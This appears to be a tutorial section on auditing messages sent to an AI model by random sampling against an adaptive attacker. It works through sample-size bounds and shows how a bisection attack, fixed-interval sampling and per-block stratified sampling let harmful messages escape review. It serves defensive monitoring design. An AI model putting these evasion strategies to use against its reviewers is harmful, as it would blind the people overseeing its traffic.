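So far, the evaluator has written the test prompts. An auditor may instead have to sample messages that users send. Suppose a company reviews some of the messages sent to its model, and an attacker can tell which ones the company reviewed and use that information to choose the next message.

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) models sampling against an adaptive attacker as a game. In each round, the attacker submits a message, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the attacker sees the decision. The attacker wants the sample to misrepresent the stream of submitted messages. The auditor lists the patterns that matter, such as "harmful" or "in Hindi and about fraud". The sample is representative if, for every pattern on the list, the share of matching messages in the sample is within ε of the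 share in the stream.

#### One pattern

If the auditor cares only about a single pattern fixed in advance, such as messages that a given judge flags as harmful, random sampling works almost as well against an adaptive attacker as on a fixed stream. Suppose the auditor reviews each of n messages independently with probability p. After each message, we calculate

(harmful messages reviewed)/(np) − (harmful messages sent)/n.

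A harmless message doesn't change this difference. A harmful one raises it by 1/(np) − 1/n with probability p and lowers it by 1/n otherwise, so the expected change is

p × [1/(np) − 1/n] − (1 − p)/n = 0.

The attacker chooses each message before the auditor's random choice, so the attacker can't push the difference in either direction on average. This makes the sequence of differences a martingale, and standard results show that a sequence of this kind rarely moves far from its starting point. Weighting verdicts by the recorded selection probabilities protects an adaptive evaluator's estimate in the same way, since each weighted verdict has the right expected value whatever happened before.

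#### Many patterns

To represent many patterns at once, the auditor needs a larger sample. For a sample of fixed size drawn uniformly from the stream, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that it is enough to take

2 × [ln|R| + ln(2/δ)] / ε²

messages, where |R| is the number of patterns and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The proof gives each pattern an equal share of δ and adds up the risks. With ε = 5 percentage points and δ = 5%, the sample sizes are:

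| Number of patterns | Messages to review |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,500 |
| 1 million | 14,000 |
| 4.3 billion (2³²) | 20,700 |

The number of patterns therefore has only a moderate effect. The error limit matters more, since reducing it to one percentage point would take 25 times as many messages.

On a fixed stream, the sample size can depend on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the family of patterns instead of the number of patterns. A family shatters a set of messages if, for every subset, one of its patterns matches the messages in that subset and no others in the set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

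Suppose each message has a risk score between 0 and 1, and the patterns are thresholds such as "a score of at most b". Dogariu and Yu (2023), in *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning*, explain why such thresholds have VC dimension 1. A threshold can include or exclude any single message, but if two messages score 0.3 and 0.7, no threshold includes the second without the first. On a fixed stream, a sample whose size depends only on ε and δ therefore represents every threshold at once, even if there are infinitely many.

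#### The bisection attack

An adaptive attacker can defeat that sample. The attacker keeps track of a range of scores, starting with the full range from 0 to 1, and always sends a message with the score in the middle. If the auditor reviews it, the attacker moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. The first six rounds might go like this:

| Round | Range | Score sent | Reviewed? |
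|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | No |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.3125 | No |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.28125 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 | 0.296875 | No |

Every message the auditor reviews scores lower than every message the auditor doesn't review, however long the attack continues. All the reviewed messages in the table score at most 0.28125, but only a third of all the messages do.

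This is consistent with the result for a single pattern. After a few rounds, nearly all the messages fall on the same side of any threshold fixed in advance, so the auditor's estimate for that threshold is still accurate. The error appears at thresholds that depend on the sample, such as the highest or the median reviewed score. An auditor who decides what counts as harmful after looking at the reviewed messages can make this error.

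The attack has practical limits. Each round halves the range, so 1,000 rounds require scores with about 1,000 binary digits. In a version described by Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, the attacker sends scores near the top of the range. The range then shrinks more slowly because the auditor doesn't review most messages, but the number of possible scores still has to be enormous. They prove that the attack works against a sample of fixed size k when k is below a constant times ln|R|/ln n. If a classifier's scores are 32-bit numbers, there are at most 2³² thresholds, and the 20,700 messages in the earlier table are enough against any attacker. A real attacker would also find it hard to write messages with exact scores.

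#### The link to online learning

*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) shows that a sample can represent a family of patterns against an adaptive attacker, no matter how long the stream is, exactly when a program can learn that family online. An online learner predicts one item at a time against an opponent who picks each item and then reveals the correct answer. For a family that can be learned this way, the program's average number of mistakes per item gets ever closer to that of the best pattern in the family.

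The measure that replaces the VC dimension is the Littlestone dimension. Picture a tree of yes-or-no questions, each asking whether some message matches the unknown pattern, where the next question depends on the last answer. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree in which every possible sequence of answers fits some pattern in the family. If this depth is d, a sample of order

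(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

is large enough.

The bisection attack follows such a tree, with the auditor's decisions as the answers. For thresholds on N possible scores, d is about log₂ N, so the new result is no better than the one based on ln|R|. With infinitely many possible scores, d is infinite and no fixed sample size is enough. But for patterns that each match one exact message, d is only 1, however many messages are possible. An auditor can therefore estimate how often attackers repeat any particular message without needing a larger sample when more messages are possible.

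This kind of feedback can occur without an attacker. Alon and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that estimates traffic from a sample of drivers and then sends drivers to less crowded roads, which changes the traffic. Similarly, a company might update its filters after each review, and users might then rephrase their requests.

#### Why the sampling has to be unpredictable

All these guarantees require the auditor's random choices to be private. An auditor who reviews every 100th message makes no random choices, so an attacker who knows the rule can make all the messages in between harmful. The auditor will then find no harmful messages, even though 99% of the stream is harmful. Starting from a secret random position helps only until the attacker learns that a particular message was reviewed, because they can then work out which later messages will be reviewed.

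Stratified sampling over time has a similar weakness. Suppose the auditor divides the stream into blocks of 100 messages and reviews one message at a random position in each. An attacker who can see the reviews sends harmless messages until the block's review, then harmful ones until the block ends. On average, 49.5% of the stream is harmful and the auditor sees none of it. This strategy fails if the auditor instead reviews each message independently with probability 1%, because one review then doesn't make the next less likely.

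An attacker can exploit evenly spaced samples because each choice gives information about the remaining ones. Independent random choices are therefore safer when the auditor has to review messages as they arrive. If the auditor can store the messages and sample them later, the attacker can no longer react, so stratified or evenly spread samples are safe.
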